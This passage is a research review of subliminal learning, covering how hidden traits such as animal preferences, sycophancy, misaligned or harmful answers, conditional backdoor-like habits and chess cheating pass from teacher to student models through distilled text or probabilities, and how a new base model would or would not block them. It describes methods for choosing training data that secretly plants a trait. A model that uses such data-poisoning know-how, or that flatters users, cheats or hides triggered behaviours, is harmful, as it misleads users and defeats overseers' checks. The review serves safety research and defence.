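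Ablations that disabled one part of the process at a time confirm that the influence runs through the hidden layers. A student that trained only its auxiliary output layer scored 8.37%, the same as an untrained student, while one that trained only its hidden layers scored 73.11%. When the student shared the teacher's starting weights, its individual training steps were noisy but consistently went in the right direction. When the starting weights differed, the steps showed almost no tendency in either direction.

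Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite, but their mathematics supports a weaker claim. With a different base, the two stages are no longer mirror images, so they aren't guaranteed to combine helpfully, though they still could. The 9.52% result doesn't establish that shared initialization is required either, because a student with entirely new starting weights also has new digit outputs, and Brockers and colleagues showed that new digit outputs alone are enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The kernel account predicts no transfer on average for an untrained network with random weights, but its prediction for a pretrained network depends on how similar that network's learned features are to the teacher's.

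In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the signal in the data by comparing teachers with different biases. The teachers would choose different next tokens at only about 5–18% of positions. Students trained only on the tokens at those positions, called divergence tokens, still acquired the bias, while students trained on all the other tokens acquired little or none of it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found the signal even more concentrated by another measure. The five most informative tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts in sequences from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in sequences from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses.

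A student with a different base could pick up the trait from divergence tokens if its own base model, given the same bias, would tend to make the same choices. Researchers could measure this before training a student by giving the new base the owl prompt and counting how often it agrees with the teacher at those positions. One of Schrodi's experiments is weak evidence that agreement between families is low. Mixing number lists from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same bias usually suppressed transfer, but if both teachers' lists had carried the same signal, they should have reinforced each other. However, transfer may also have fallen because mixing left the student with less data from the teacher that shared its base.

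### The role of low-rank adapters

Nief and colleagues considered the training method most important. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer in three models when they trained without low-rank adapters. They also found none with plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for all weights instead of adjusting it for each.

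Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without adapters, even with plain gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, Feng (2026) traced the earlier pattern to two choices. Nief's group had used a single learning rate throughout, although small adapters need a higher one, and only 10,000 examples, which were too few for large adapters or full training. With up to a million examples, full training also produced transfer. Variety mattered more than repetition, since 40 passes over 10,000 examples never matched two passes over 25,800.

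If transfer depended on adapters, a developer could prevent it by training all the weights, and the choice of base would matter less. The dispute matters more for interpreting failed transfers, because every student in it shared its teacher's base and many still acquired nothing at first. Measurement can also hide transfer. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of the answer "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student almost never gave that answer for a thousand steps because the sampling settings discarded unlikely words. Cloud's group used the same adapter rank for all its open-model students, so the failure between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 could reflect either a barrier between bases or a training recipe that would also have failed with many students that shared the teacher's base.

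## Do hidden traits pass between independently trained base models?

The failed transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 could reflect a barrier between base models or only a poor training recipe. Finding out which requires many students, many recipes, and pairs of models that differ in known ways. Tang and colleagues ran such experiments in 2026 with tens of thousands of students, and traits did pass between independently trained models. Transfer was usually much weaker than between models with the same base when students learned only from number lists, but a different base gave little protection when they learned from the teacher's probabilities.

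### Changing one thing at a time

Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, and its PolyPythia variants. Some variants have the same starting weights as the original but were trained on the data in a different order, while others have both different starting weights and a different data order. The researchers had to pretrain their own models with new starting weights and the original data order, because the models released for that purpose turned out to have the original's starting weights. To vary the pretraining text itself, they used OLMo models with about a billion weights, each pretrained on one of three large text collections (Dolma, DCLM or C4). They also paired Pythia-160M with the larger Pythia-410M, whose different dimensions rule out shared starting weights, and with OLMo, which has a different architecture.

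Base models don't answer questions, so the researchers adapted the owl experiment. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete 50 sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", with one animal. The animal was a dog, cat, lion or pig for Pythia and usually an elephant for OLMo. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 of these continuations. To test for transfer, the researchers gave the student 50 new sentence openings and measured the probability that the next word was the animal's name. This method detects changes too small to show up in a sample of answers. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before it was fine-tuned to prefer the animal.

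Transfer depends so heavily on the recipe that an average over many recipes can hide it. So for most pairs of base models, the researchers tried ten teachers and 30 to 56 ways of training the student, and counted what they call exceedances, which are students that give the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair. For example, if the controls for one pair give "dog" probabilities between 0.3% and 2%, a student at 2.1% is an exceedance, but one at 1.9% is not, even if the control with the same recipe is at 0.5%.

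Some students will pass this test by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers randomly reassigned which runs counted as controls 20,000 times and counted the exceedances each time. Among Pythia pairs with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students were exceedances. Only 5% of the reassignments gave more than 586, and none gave as many as 5,010. The other kinds of difference between teacher and student also produced far more exceedances than chance would explain.

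| Teacher and student | Exceedances, as a share of all students | Median gain among exceedances, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
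| OLMo, different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different initialization and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M with Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians cover only the students in which transfer clearly occurred. For Pythia with OLMo, that excludes 86% of students, so a developer shouldn't expect a 2.5-point gain from an arbitrary run. Averages from the same experiments include the failures. Pythia students' preference for dogs rose about 45 points more when the teacher shared their base than when the teacher's base had different starting weights and data order. For OLMo students and elephants, the difference was about 9 points.

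The medians also combine animals with very different results. For Pythia teachers and students that differed in both starting weights and data order, the median was 0.8 points overall, but 5.6 for dogs and 0.4 for pigs. Before training, these small models gave each animal a probability of roughly 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 points could double a preference and still be hard to notice. But one student in this group gained 61 points, and 5% of the group's exceedances were gains of more than 9 points.

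The theorem about the first training step requires teacher and student to have identical weights when the teacher's extra training begins, and only the same-model pairs meet this condition. Two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but train on different text have different weights by then. Shared initial weights still helped in Pythia, where they made transfer clearly stronger than a shared data order did. OLMo students lost most of the effect whenever the teacher had a different base, and shared initial weights made no detectable difference.

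The students became fonder of dogs specifically, not of animals in general. In a check on ten animals, Pythia-160M students whose teachers had different base models gained 4.2 points in their preference for dogs, while their preference for any other animal rose by no more than 0.1. Preferences for trees and colours also passed between independent models, although a few, such as the preference for pine, did not transfer reliably in some settings.

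### Larger models

The Pythia and OLMo students are tiny by current standards, and none was trained as an assistant. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. Students with the teacher's own base usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the number lists, while students with another base were still gaining, on average, when training stopped after 20. Few developers would fine-tune a model for that long on so little data. But transfer was statistically detectable after much shorter training, and OLMo students acquired preferences from teachers with other bases with almost no damage, so the damage doesn't explain the transfer.

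In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a test on larger chat models. A Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love cats wrote one million number lists, and the researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama 3.1 student on all of them with the same settings. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the setting. The Llama student named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

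This result is only suggestive. The researchers ran each setting once, although runs on 200,000 lists, with two students of each kind, showed the same gap. They also compared the Llama student with Llama before training, rather than with a control student trained on neutral numbers, so training on any numbers could explain part of the small rise. If the rise is real, it took a hundred times as many examples as Tang's Pythia and OLMo students received. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found a few modest cases of transfer through numbers between Qwen and Google's Gemma models, which also suggests that preferences can pass between families of chat models.

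Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they tried to pass letter counting to a different base. They trained a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron on their letter-counting teacher's ordinary answers, which had raised the accuracy of a student with the teacher's base. The Nemotron student scored 9.5% at letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for Nemotron before training. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct practice raised its score to 80.9%. This result is better evidence of a barrier between bases than the original failure between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, because the same kind of data had worked within a single base. But most Pythia students on other bases also failed to beat all their controls, and transfer became clear only when the researchers tried many recipes.

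### What another model could find in the numbers

A student with a different base can pick up the teacher's bias only if it also associates something in the numbers with the animal. Tang's group tested a very simple candidate, the frequency of each number. They counted how often each value came first in a biased teacher's replies. Then they took lists from the same base model without the bias and replaced each number with a random draw in the teacher's proportions. If the teacher began 3% of its replies with 412, about 3% of the new numbers were 412. This removed the order of the teacher's numbers and any relation between those numbers and the prompt.

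Pythia students trained on these artificial lists still showed 40% to 92% of the transfer that the teacher's real lists produced. This transfer depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers assigned the same frequencies to different numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell nearly to control levels in five of six comparisons. In OLMo, replacing the real lists with artificial ones left only 5% to 36% of the transfer.

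The Pythia teachers in this test wrote on average only slightly more than one number per reply, so there was hardly any order to destroy. In larger chat models, the groups led by Cloud and Schrodi found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the transfer. The Pythia test does show that a preference can pass from teacher to student through a statistic as simple as number frequencies. But its teachers and students had the same base, so it doesn't show that frequencies carry traits between different bases. A different model could also respond to those frequencies if pretraining had given it some of the same links between numbers and animals.

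Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory that predicts such overlap. They describe a language model only by the probabilities it assigns. Let s be a system prompt, p a question and r an answer. Their hypothesis is that two lists of numbers, one for the prompt and one for the question and answer together, are enough to approximate the logarithm of the answer's probability:

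log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The dot stands for the inner product. The lists have about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible prompts and answers.

Under this hypothesis, the owl prompt corresponds to a direction, v = φ(owl prompt) − φ(no prompt). If v · ψ(p, r) is positive, the owl prompt makes the answer r more likely. Number lists written under the owl prompt tend to have slightly positive values, because the prompt influenced which numbers the teacher chose. Training on many such lists pushes the student in the direction of the sum of their ψ vectors. If 10,000 lists each have a value of 0.01, the sum has a value of 100. The lists' unrelated features point in many directions and partly cancel. After enough lists, the student behaves somewhat as if it had received the owl prompt, although no single list looks suspicious.

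The argument so far concerns one model. Extending the prediction to other models requires assuming that ψ, the description of each question and answer, is roughly the same in every model and changes little during fine-tuning. Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) state this assumption explicitly in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Under this assumption, the same data pushes every student in roughly the same direction, so a student with a new base will acquire the trait if the owl prompt would also have moved it that way.

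Some evidence supports the assumption. According to Shetty and colleagues, earlier work by Golowich's group found that this low-dimensional structure is absent from a network with random weights and emerges during pretraining, and that different models show many of the same regularities. Two independent base models could share a structure that comes from learning language rather than from their random starting weights. Results from Tang's group are consistent with this. The group repeated the number experiment with copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in pretraining. Teachers from early copies learned the animal preference almost perfectly, but hardly any of it reached their students. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining. Teacher and student also started from identical weights in the early copies, so if shared starting weights were all that mattered, more of the preference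 should have transferred there.

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the prediction on preference data, in which each example has two answers and marks one as better. They showed that training on parts of existing collections could induce a chosen behaviour that the examples did not mention. In one case, students replied in Spanish after training on data that contained no Spanish. They reported that the effects persisted in models with different architectures. Hu and colleagues later used the same approach to induce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and misaligned behaviour. Both traits increased in every student model they tried, compared with students trained on a random part of the same collection.

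These results support the theory for ordinary language and for deliberately chosen data. Number lists may be different, because two models might have similar associations with an English answer but different ones with a number such as 412. The experiment by Blank and colleagues suggests this, since steering did not help OLMo-3 predict Qwen's numbers. When they repeated the test with two models from the OLMo-3 family, steering helped each one predict the other's numbers. The theory can explain why transfer between bases happens, but the strength of the transfer depends on how much of ψ the two models share for the data in question. Models from unrelated families seem to share little of it for numbers.

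Draganov and colleagues (2026), like the earlier post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, found that ordinary text could pass a favourable sentiment towards a person, place or religion between model families. Feng and colleagues found evidence that such text keeps faint traces of meaning that filters miss. Any model that reads the language could pick up these traces.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

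For soft labels, Tang's group gave teachers a preference in a more natural way, by fine-tuning each one on about 8,000 invented documents. These were about other subjects, such as a town festival or a children's party, but mentioned in passing how popular bears are. The student then continued short extracts from the Pile, Pythia's pretraining data, and the teacher scored the continuations. A filter rejected any that mentioned an animal. Control students learned from teachers whose documents contained neutral details, such as a model lighthouse on a library shelf.

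The researchers tried all 100 teacher-student combinations of ten versions of Pythia-160M, for both bears and lions. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and students with the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. The researchers then tested larger models and models from other families, including AMD-OLMo-1B and small Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. The preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, counting only average gains of at least 2 percentage points. In the other four pairs, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher was a much larger Pythia model.

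In 13 of the 30 pairs, students acquired more of the preference for bears from a teacher with a different base than from one with their own base. The difference was about 30 points when AMD-OLMo-1B taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. Stronger preferences in the teachers cannot fully explain this, because in 5 of the 13 pairs the teacher with the different base had the weaker preference for bears.

Soft labels probably carry the trait between bases so easily because they give a probability for every token at every position, including the animal's name, even though the text never mentions it. A bear-loving teacher raises the probability of "bear" in many contexts, and the student learns to do the same. This requires a shared vocabulary but no shared quirks. The students soon began to write about the animal themselves. In a sample of runs, the filter removed about a quarter of their continuations,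 compared with one in twenty-five for the controls.

To see what was left without the names, the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 tokens that name common animals. Transfer dropped sharply but stayed above the controls when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M. Almost none survived when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. The signal that remained without animal names therefore transferred poorly to the other base, much as the number lists did. This result comes from only one pair of models, and even the transfer that survived within a single base may have used related words that the researchers had not removed.

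The experiment that left the names in is more realistic for a developer worried about an unknown trait, because that developer has no list of tokens to remove. The experiments required the teacher and student to share at least part of their vocabulary, so where two tokenizers differed, the researchers compared only the tokens they had in common. The results are weaker evidence about pairs of models with very different tokenizers, for which this method would need some way of matching tokens.

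### Good senders and good receivers

Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to students with its own base, but it acquired little from any of them. Large asymmetries like this also appeared under hard labels, sometimes between models of the same size and architecture. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on C4 passed on its preference for elephants comparatively well, and the one pretrained on Dolma acquired it comparatively easily. A base model's ability to pass on a trait therefore seems to be separate from its ability to acquire one.

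Tang's group studied these abilities by using copies from different points in a model's pretraining as teachers and students in every combination. They found that a simple product described the results well:

transfer ≈ (teacher's ability to send) × (student's ability to receive).

Across 13 sets of Pythia experiments, this formula accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation in transfer. It was more accurate than one that added the two abilities. It also worked for three of four OLMo models.

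Suppose model A has a sending ability of 0.9 and a receiving ability of 0.2, while model B has 0.5 and 0.8. The formula then gives a transfer of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from A to B, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from B to A, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from A to a student with A's own base. A developer who tested A's data on another copy of A would find a weak effect and might conclude that the data was fairly harmless, although it would affect B four times as strongly.

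The soft-label experiments included cases of this imbalance. Teachers made from a Pythia-160M model after 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps passed a preference for bears to students made from much later steps. Teachers from the later steps had a stronger preference for bears, but passed almost none of it to students from step 2,000. This was true in all 33 sets of experiments that included this comparison.

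The formula comes from comparing stages of a single pretraining run, which share a history. It is a reasonable guess that it also explains why transfer between independent base models is so lopsided, but nobody has fitted it to a large set of unrelated models. The results are also less regular than the formula suggests, because the strongest senders and receivers varied by animal. Pythia-160M picked up traits poorly from larger models' soft labels, but in the number experiments it acquired a preference for dogs from other models of its size more readily than they did from one another.

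How a teacher acquired its preference can also affect how much of it passes to students. Some teachers were trained on documents that mentioned bears near the beginning, and others on documents that mentioned them near the end. Both groups showed about the same preference for bears, but the first group passed on far less of it to students with the same base model. The strength of a trait in a teacher therefore only partly predicts how much of it a student will acquire.

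It is therefore hard to predict how well a new base would protect against inherited traits. The safest base would be one that doesn't readily pick up traits from the old model, but a developer can measure this only for traits that somebody has thought to test, and a result for a preference for dogs may not hold for a political bias.

### How much a new base weakens transfer

Hard-label distillation through numbers transfers traits much less between different base models than within one, but the size of the reduction varies. For Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, clear transfer was about a fifth as common as within one base, and the median gain when it occurred was about one fortieth as large. In a few Pythia runs, however, using a different base barely reduced transfer. For OLMo models with different starting weights and corpora, clear transfer was a little under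 half as common, and the median gain was about a quarter as large. From Qwen to Llama, transfer dropped roughly tenfold or more.

These figures come from at most a million short examples, whereas a developer might train a successor on far more text from an older model. It is unknown whether transfer between bases keeps growing with more data, as Feng and colleagues found within one base. If it does, the few percent in the Llama student would be a low estimate for a successor.

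Under soft-label distillation, a new base does not reliably weaken transfer, at least when the two models share most of their vocabulary, and it sometimes made transfer stronger. A developer who switches bases to leave hidden traits behind should therefore train the successor only on the old model's text, even though it would learn faster from the old model's probabilities.

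## Which inherited traits would a change of base model leave in place?

A successor with a new base, trained only on an old model's text, would still learn any trait that the text openly shows. Suppose the old model flatters its users, for example by calling a clumsy poem extraordinary. After training on thousands of such replies, any competent student model will give similar ones, whatever weights it started from. A base that couldn't learn flattery from these examples would be a poor choice for a successor, because it couldn't learn much else from them either.

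A successor can learn flattery from the meaning of its teacher's text, which any reader could in principle notice. It can also pick up traits from statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. Some of these patterns are private, meaning they influence only networks closely related to the teacher. Others are common, meaning they influence many networks because separately trained models have learned some of the same associations. A new base model protects only against private patterns, so traits passed on through meaning or common patterns can remain.

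Private and common patterns differ in degree. Animal preferences in number lists seem mostly private, since they transferred only weakly between base models in Tang and colleagues' experiments. In their work on steering vectors, Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 on OLMo-3's numbers and OLMo-3 on Qwen2.5's, for cats, dogs and tigers. Four of the six students named the animal less often than before training, and none gained more than 1.3 percentage points.

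A reader's comment on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* proposed using "subliminal learning" only for transfer that fails between different models, and "subtle generalization" for transfer that works between them. Under that definition, changing the base model always stops subliminal learning, but a developer would still need to know how much of a successor's behaviour came from subtle generalization.

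### Meaning that a filter misses

Text can carry a trait through its meaning even after careful filtering. Draganov and colleagues found that sentiments passed between model families through text they had strictly filtered. When the teacher was prompted to favor the United Kingdom, for example, they removed every answer that mentioned the country. They also told a language model which preference to look for and asked it to flag even subtle signs of it.

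Even so, Feng and colleagues report that later investigators and language models could often identify the preference by reading what remained. An answer about afternoon snacks might recommend scones without naming any country. One such answer would not prove a preference, but a few thousand could shift any student model that associates scones with Britain. Changing the base model does not protect against this, though reading the data more carefully might.

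### Sycophancy from neutral-looking answers

Some training data transfers a serious trait between model families even though nobody has found the trait in any single example. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-3-7B learned to give in to users who wrongly correct it. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. The user then objected, for instance with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaging over 11 wordings of the objection.

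OLMo-3-7B gave in to the user 12% of the time before its training on preference data and 32% afterwards. This stage used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the better answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B the worse one. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to the user. When the researchers trained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

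The pairs in OLMo's preference data hardly ever showed a user objecting to an answer. Only 4% of the data consisted of longer conversations, and a text search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact. None of these showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method linked to the behaviour had little effect, although the same method worked for other behaviours. Tülu 3, a model based on Llama 3.1, also showed the behaviour more than twice as often after training on answers from the same two Qwen models.

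The researchers then trained OLMo on answers from 15 pairs of teachers and found that a simple quantity predicted the result:

ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred teacher ÷ sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher).

If the preferred teacher gives in 40% of the time and the rejected one 2%, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3. If both give in 40% of the time, the logarithm is 0, so the student should learn little sycophancy from the comparison, even though both teachers are sycophantic. This logarithm explained 76% of the variation between students. The larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so the correlation alone cannot fully separate the effect of a gap in sycophancy from that of a gap in ability. Ordinary training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase in sycophancy.

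A model can even pass on a trait without writing any of the data. Hu and colleagues asked a small OLMo-2 model to score 740,000 existing preference pairs, using the method that Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced. The score measures how much a chosen system prompt, such as an instruction to agree with the user about everything, increases the model's preference for the better answer:

score = log(P(better | prompt) ÷ P(worse | prompt)) − log(P(better) ÷ P(worse)).

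Suppose the model normally assigns the better answer twice the probability of the worse one, but six times the probability under the sycophantic prompt. The score is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. The researchers kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores and cut every answer to its first 20 tokens. They repeated the selection with a prompt describing an AI that wants to harm people. The students that became more sycophantic or misaligned included four models unrelated to the scorer: Llama 3.1, OLMo-3, Qwen2.5 and Rnj-1. An older model that only filters or ranks a successor's data could therefore pass on a trait to a new base model, although in this experiment the researchers selected for the trait on purpose.

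Blank and colleagues tried the same selection on the Qwen-written pairs and got students hardly more sycophantic than those trained on a random subset. The signal in these pairs seems to be spread thinly across nearly all the data. A careful enough reader might be able to find it, as readers eventually found the fondness for the United Kingdom, or it might consist of associations that models share and people don't notice. Gong, Lai and colleagues offer some support for the second possibility in *Signal in the Noise*. They found that features inside language models often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and that the same odd combinations recur across architectures and training methods.

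### More serious traits within one base

The best candidates for private patterns come from three experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, which tested a new numerical skill, a conditional habit and a tendency to cheat. The teacher and student shared a base model in all three.

| Trait | Teacher | Student trained on soft labels | Comparison | Student trained on text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network's output (R²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.00 |
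| Answering in French when the prompt has a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with men's names | 17.0% at best, with 50 times the data |
| Trying to cheat at chess | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% for the untouched model | not tested |

For the numerical skill, the researchers created a tiny network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They had just invented this function, so it could not have been in any model's pretraining data. The teacher learned it from 50,000 examples, then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from both the text and the probabilities used to train the student.

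R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. The student's 0.38 beat the best linear formula, so it had learned something about the function that a linear formula can't capture. This was the best of three attempts. With two other random networks, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas for those networks. The student needed soft labels to learn the skill. A student that saw only the teacher's text scored 0.00, although it did learn to reply with four numbers separated by commas, which the untouched model almost never did.

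The French habit was stronger with soft labels but didn't require them. The three soft-label students answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with women's names, and they extended the habit to names the teacher had never trained on. Another student, which learned from text alone and used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, reached 17.0% but had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. The researchers tested the chess trait only with soft labels. Students of ordinary teachers, or of teachers altered in random ways, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating.

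None of these three traits has been tested with a different base model. The study's only such test used letter counting, which did not pass from Qwen to Nemotron. The soft-label results from Tang's group don show that the other traits would cross easily, because those students were trained on labels that included the teacher's raised probability for the word "bear". Dubiński's students received no such direct signal. For the French habit and the cheating, the soft labels covered only the 29 tokens that can appear in a list of numbers, so they included no French words or chess commands. When Tang's group removed the animal names in a similar way, almost nothing passed between two Pythia models of different sizes.

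A new base would therefore probably block the numerical skill, because nothing in human writing links lists of words to an invented, arbitrary function. The rule about women's names is almost as arbitrary. Cheating seems the most likely of the three to transfer, because every large model has been trained on text about cheating, and Hu's group did pass misaligned behaviour to unrelated models. But their data was ordinary language, and number lists may not carry such a trait between model families.

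### Changing the writer but keeping the scorer

A developer who distrusts an old model might have another model write the training text and use the old one only to score it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this would achieve very little.

The researchers made teachers by fine-tuning ordinary chat models to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each student started from the same chat model as its teacher and trained on the teacher's answers to 240 harmless prompts about other topics, after a judge model had removed any harmful answers. The researchers then measured how often each model gave harmful but coherent answers to test questions about medicine, finance and sport. For Qwen3-14B, the average rate was 49.8% for teachers, 27.1% for students trained only on the teachers' text, and 39.7%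 for students that also learned from the teachers' probabilities.

On-policy distillation produced almost as much harm, 38.9%, although the teacher scored only the tokens the student chose. Removing harmful answers before they could affect training made no real difference, which suggests that the harm did not come from the teacher giving high scores to harmful answers the student occasionally wrote.

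In another set of runs, the researchers kept the teacher and its soft labels but changed which model wrote the text. Students of a harmful Qwen teacher gave harmful answers 62.4% of the time when Qwen had written the text, 59.9% when OLMo had and 58.9% when Llama had. The pattern was similar with a Llama teacher. The researchers had given the substitute writers the same harmful training as the teacher, so their text could have carried the trait. But text from the student's own harmless starting model produced about as much transfer as the teacher's text. Under soft labels, the trait comes mainly from the model that scores the text. When a harmless teacher scored the text that had made a Llama model harmful, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%.

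Teacher and student shared a base throughout, so the study doesn't show what a new base would do, but one result offers a hint. When the researchers replaced the general prompts with mathematics problems, the rate for students of Llama teachers fell from 71.5% to 31.8%, despite more than six times as many answers. The untouched model's rate was 6.7%. Mathematics gives a teacher fewer chances to favour a harmful word, so the drop suggests that much of the trait was passed on through the meaning of the words the teacher preferred. A student with a different base could learn from those preferences too, if it shared enough of the teacher's vocabulary.

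Conditional behaviours can also spread this way. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that on-policy distillation transferred such behaviours in four teacher–student pairs, although some training prompts contained the condition that triggered the behaviour. The teacher and student in each pair came from the same model family.

### When to inspect the data instead

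A comparison student trained on a different base model exposes an inherited trait only if that student fails to learn it. The comparison could therefore catch an arbitrary skill or an odd conditional rule that the successor learned through a pattern only models with its base pick up, provided that somebody managed to draw the behaviour out. It would not catch flattery or a readiness to give in to users, because both students would learn these and give matching answers. Somebody would still have to inspect the training data, just as diverse double-compiling still requires somebody to read the source code.

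A secret loyalty might include some traits that survive a change of base model and some that don't. A student trained from a new base could pick up a general warmth towards a politician from the meaning of the text but miss an arbitrary rule about when to act on it. Both this student and one trained from the original base would show the warmth, so it would look normal. Comparing the two could reveal the rule, but only if someone tested the right condition.

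Reading a sample of the data should be enough to find open flattery. For fainter signals, Hu and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require the inspector to know the trait or train a student. It searches for a system prompt that would make the data more probable. It first learns a string of numbers that has this effect when used in place of the prompt, then has the model put that string into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. On number lists from teachers that favored an animal, the recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

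The method also worked on the preference pairs that had carried sycophancy and misalignment to unrelated models. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could usually guess the trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never led to a correct guess. A single run could still miss the trait, and one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data was only an instruction to use a friendly, playful tone. A short prompt can describe only a data set's strongest effects. The researchers tested the method on data they had built to carry a trait, whereas a developer's real data would probably contain many weaker influences at once.

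When a signal is spread through almost every example, as in OLMo's preference data, inspecting the models that produced the data may be easier. A developer could have measured how often the two Qwen models gave in to users before training OLMo on their answers, and the gap between them would have been a warning. This only works for traits someone has thought to measure, but it costs far less than pretraining a second base model.

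## How well does an independently trained student play the part of the second compiler?

In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler is confident in the method because it is hard to corrupt several compilers at once. A developer who trains a second student from an independent base model hopes for the same advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how closely training a model resembles compiling a program.

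Three other pieces apply Thompson's lecture to machine learning. In *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the compiler is an ordinary software compiler that recognises whether it is compiling a model for images or for text and plants a backdoor to suit. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, the compiler's role is filled by a coding agent that rewrites itself while its language model stays fixed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* compares a network's weights to a binary and calls for research into reading them. None of the three proposes a second base model as the second compiler, so the mapping below is an argument by analogy and not an established result.

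| Compiler test | Model test | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and recipe | Badly, if the suspect model wrote the data |
| Compiler | Base model and training process | Fairly well, since both add things the source doesn't contain |
| Unrelated second compiler | Independent base model | Partly, since two bases may have learned from the same text |
| Executable | Finished student | Well, since hardly anyone can read either |
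| Bit-for-bit comparison | Comparison of behaviour | Badly, since two sound students can differ |

No published experiment seems to have run the whole scheme. Dubiński and colleagues came close to the simplest version in their letter-counting experiment, where they trained a Qwen student and a Nemotron student on the same kind of data from the same Qwen teacher. But they knew which trait to look for and measured only that one.

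### Clean source, suspect source

Thompson's lecture includes an innocent case of a compiler adding something that its source doesn't contain. He wanted C programmers to be able to write \v for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The existing compiler didn't recognise \v, so he first wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. The new compiler accepted \v, so he could replace the 11 in the source with \v. The source no longer contained the number, but every compiler built from it still translated \v correctly because the previous binary supplied the number.

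A base model can do something similar with number lists. The lists don't mention owls, so if training on them makes a student fonder of owls, the base must have supplied the link between those numbers and owls. The lists would not have this effect on a base without that link. The analogy is strongest here, and it fits the view of Blank and colleagues that number lists carry a trait mainly through side effects specific to one model.

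The analogy is much weaker for the source code. Thompson left "no trace in source anywhere", so a clean compiler would have produced a clean binary. In distillation, the suspect model writes the training text, which corresponds to the source code, so the student could inherit a trait even if its base model is clean.

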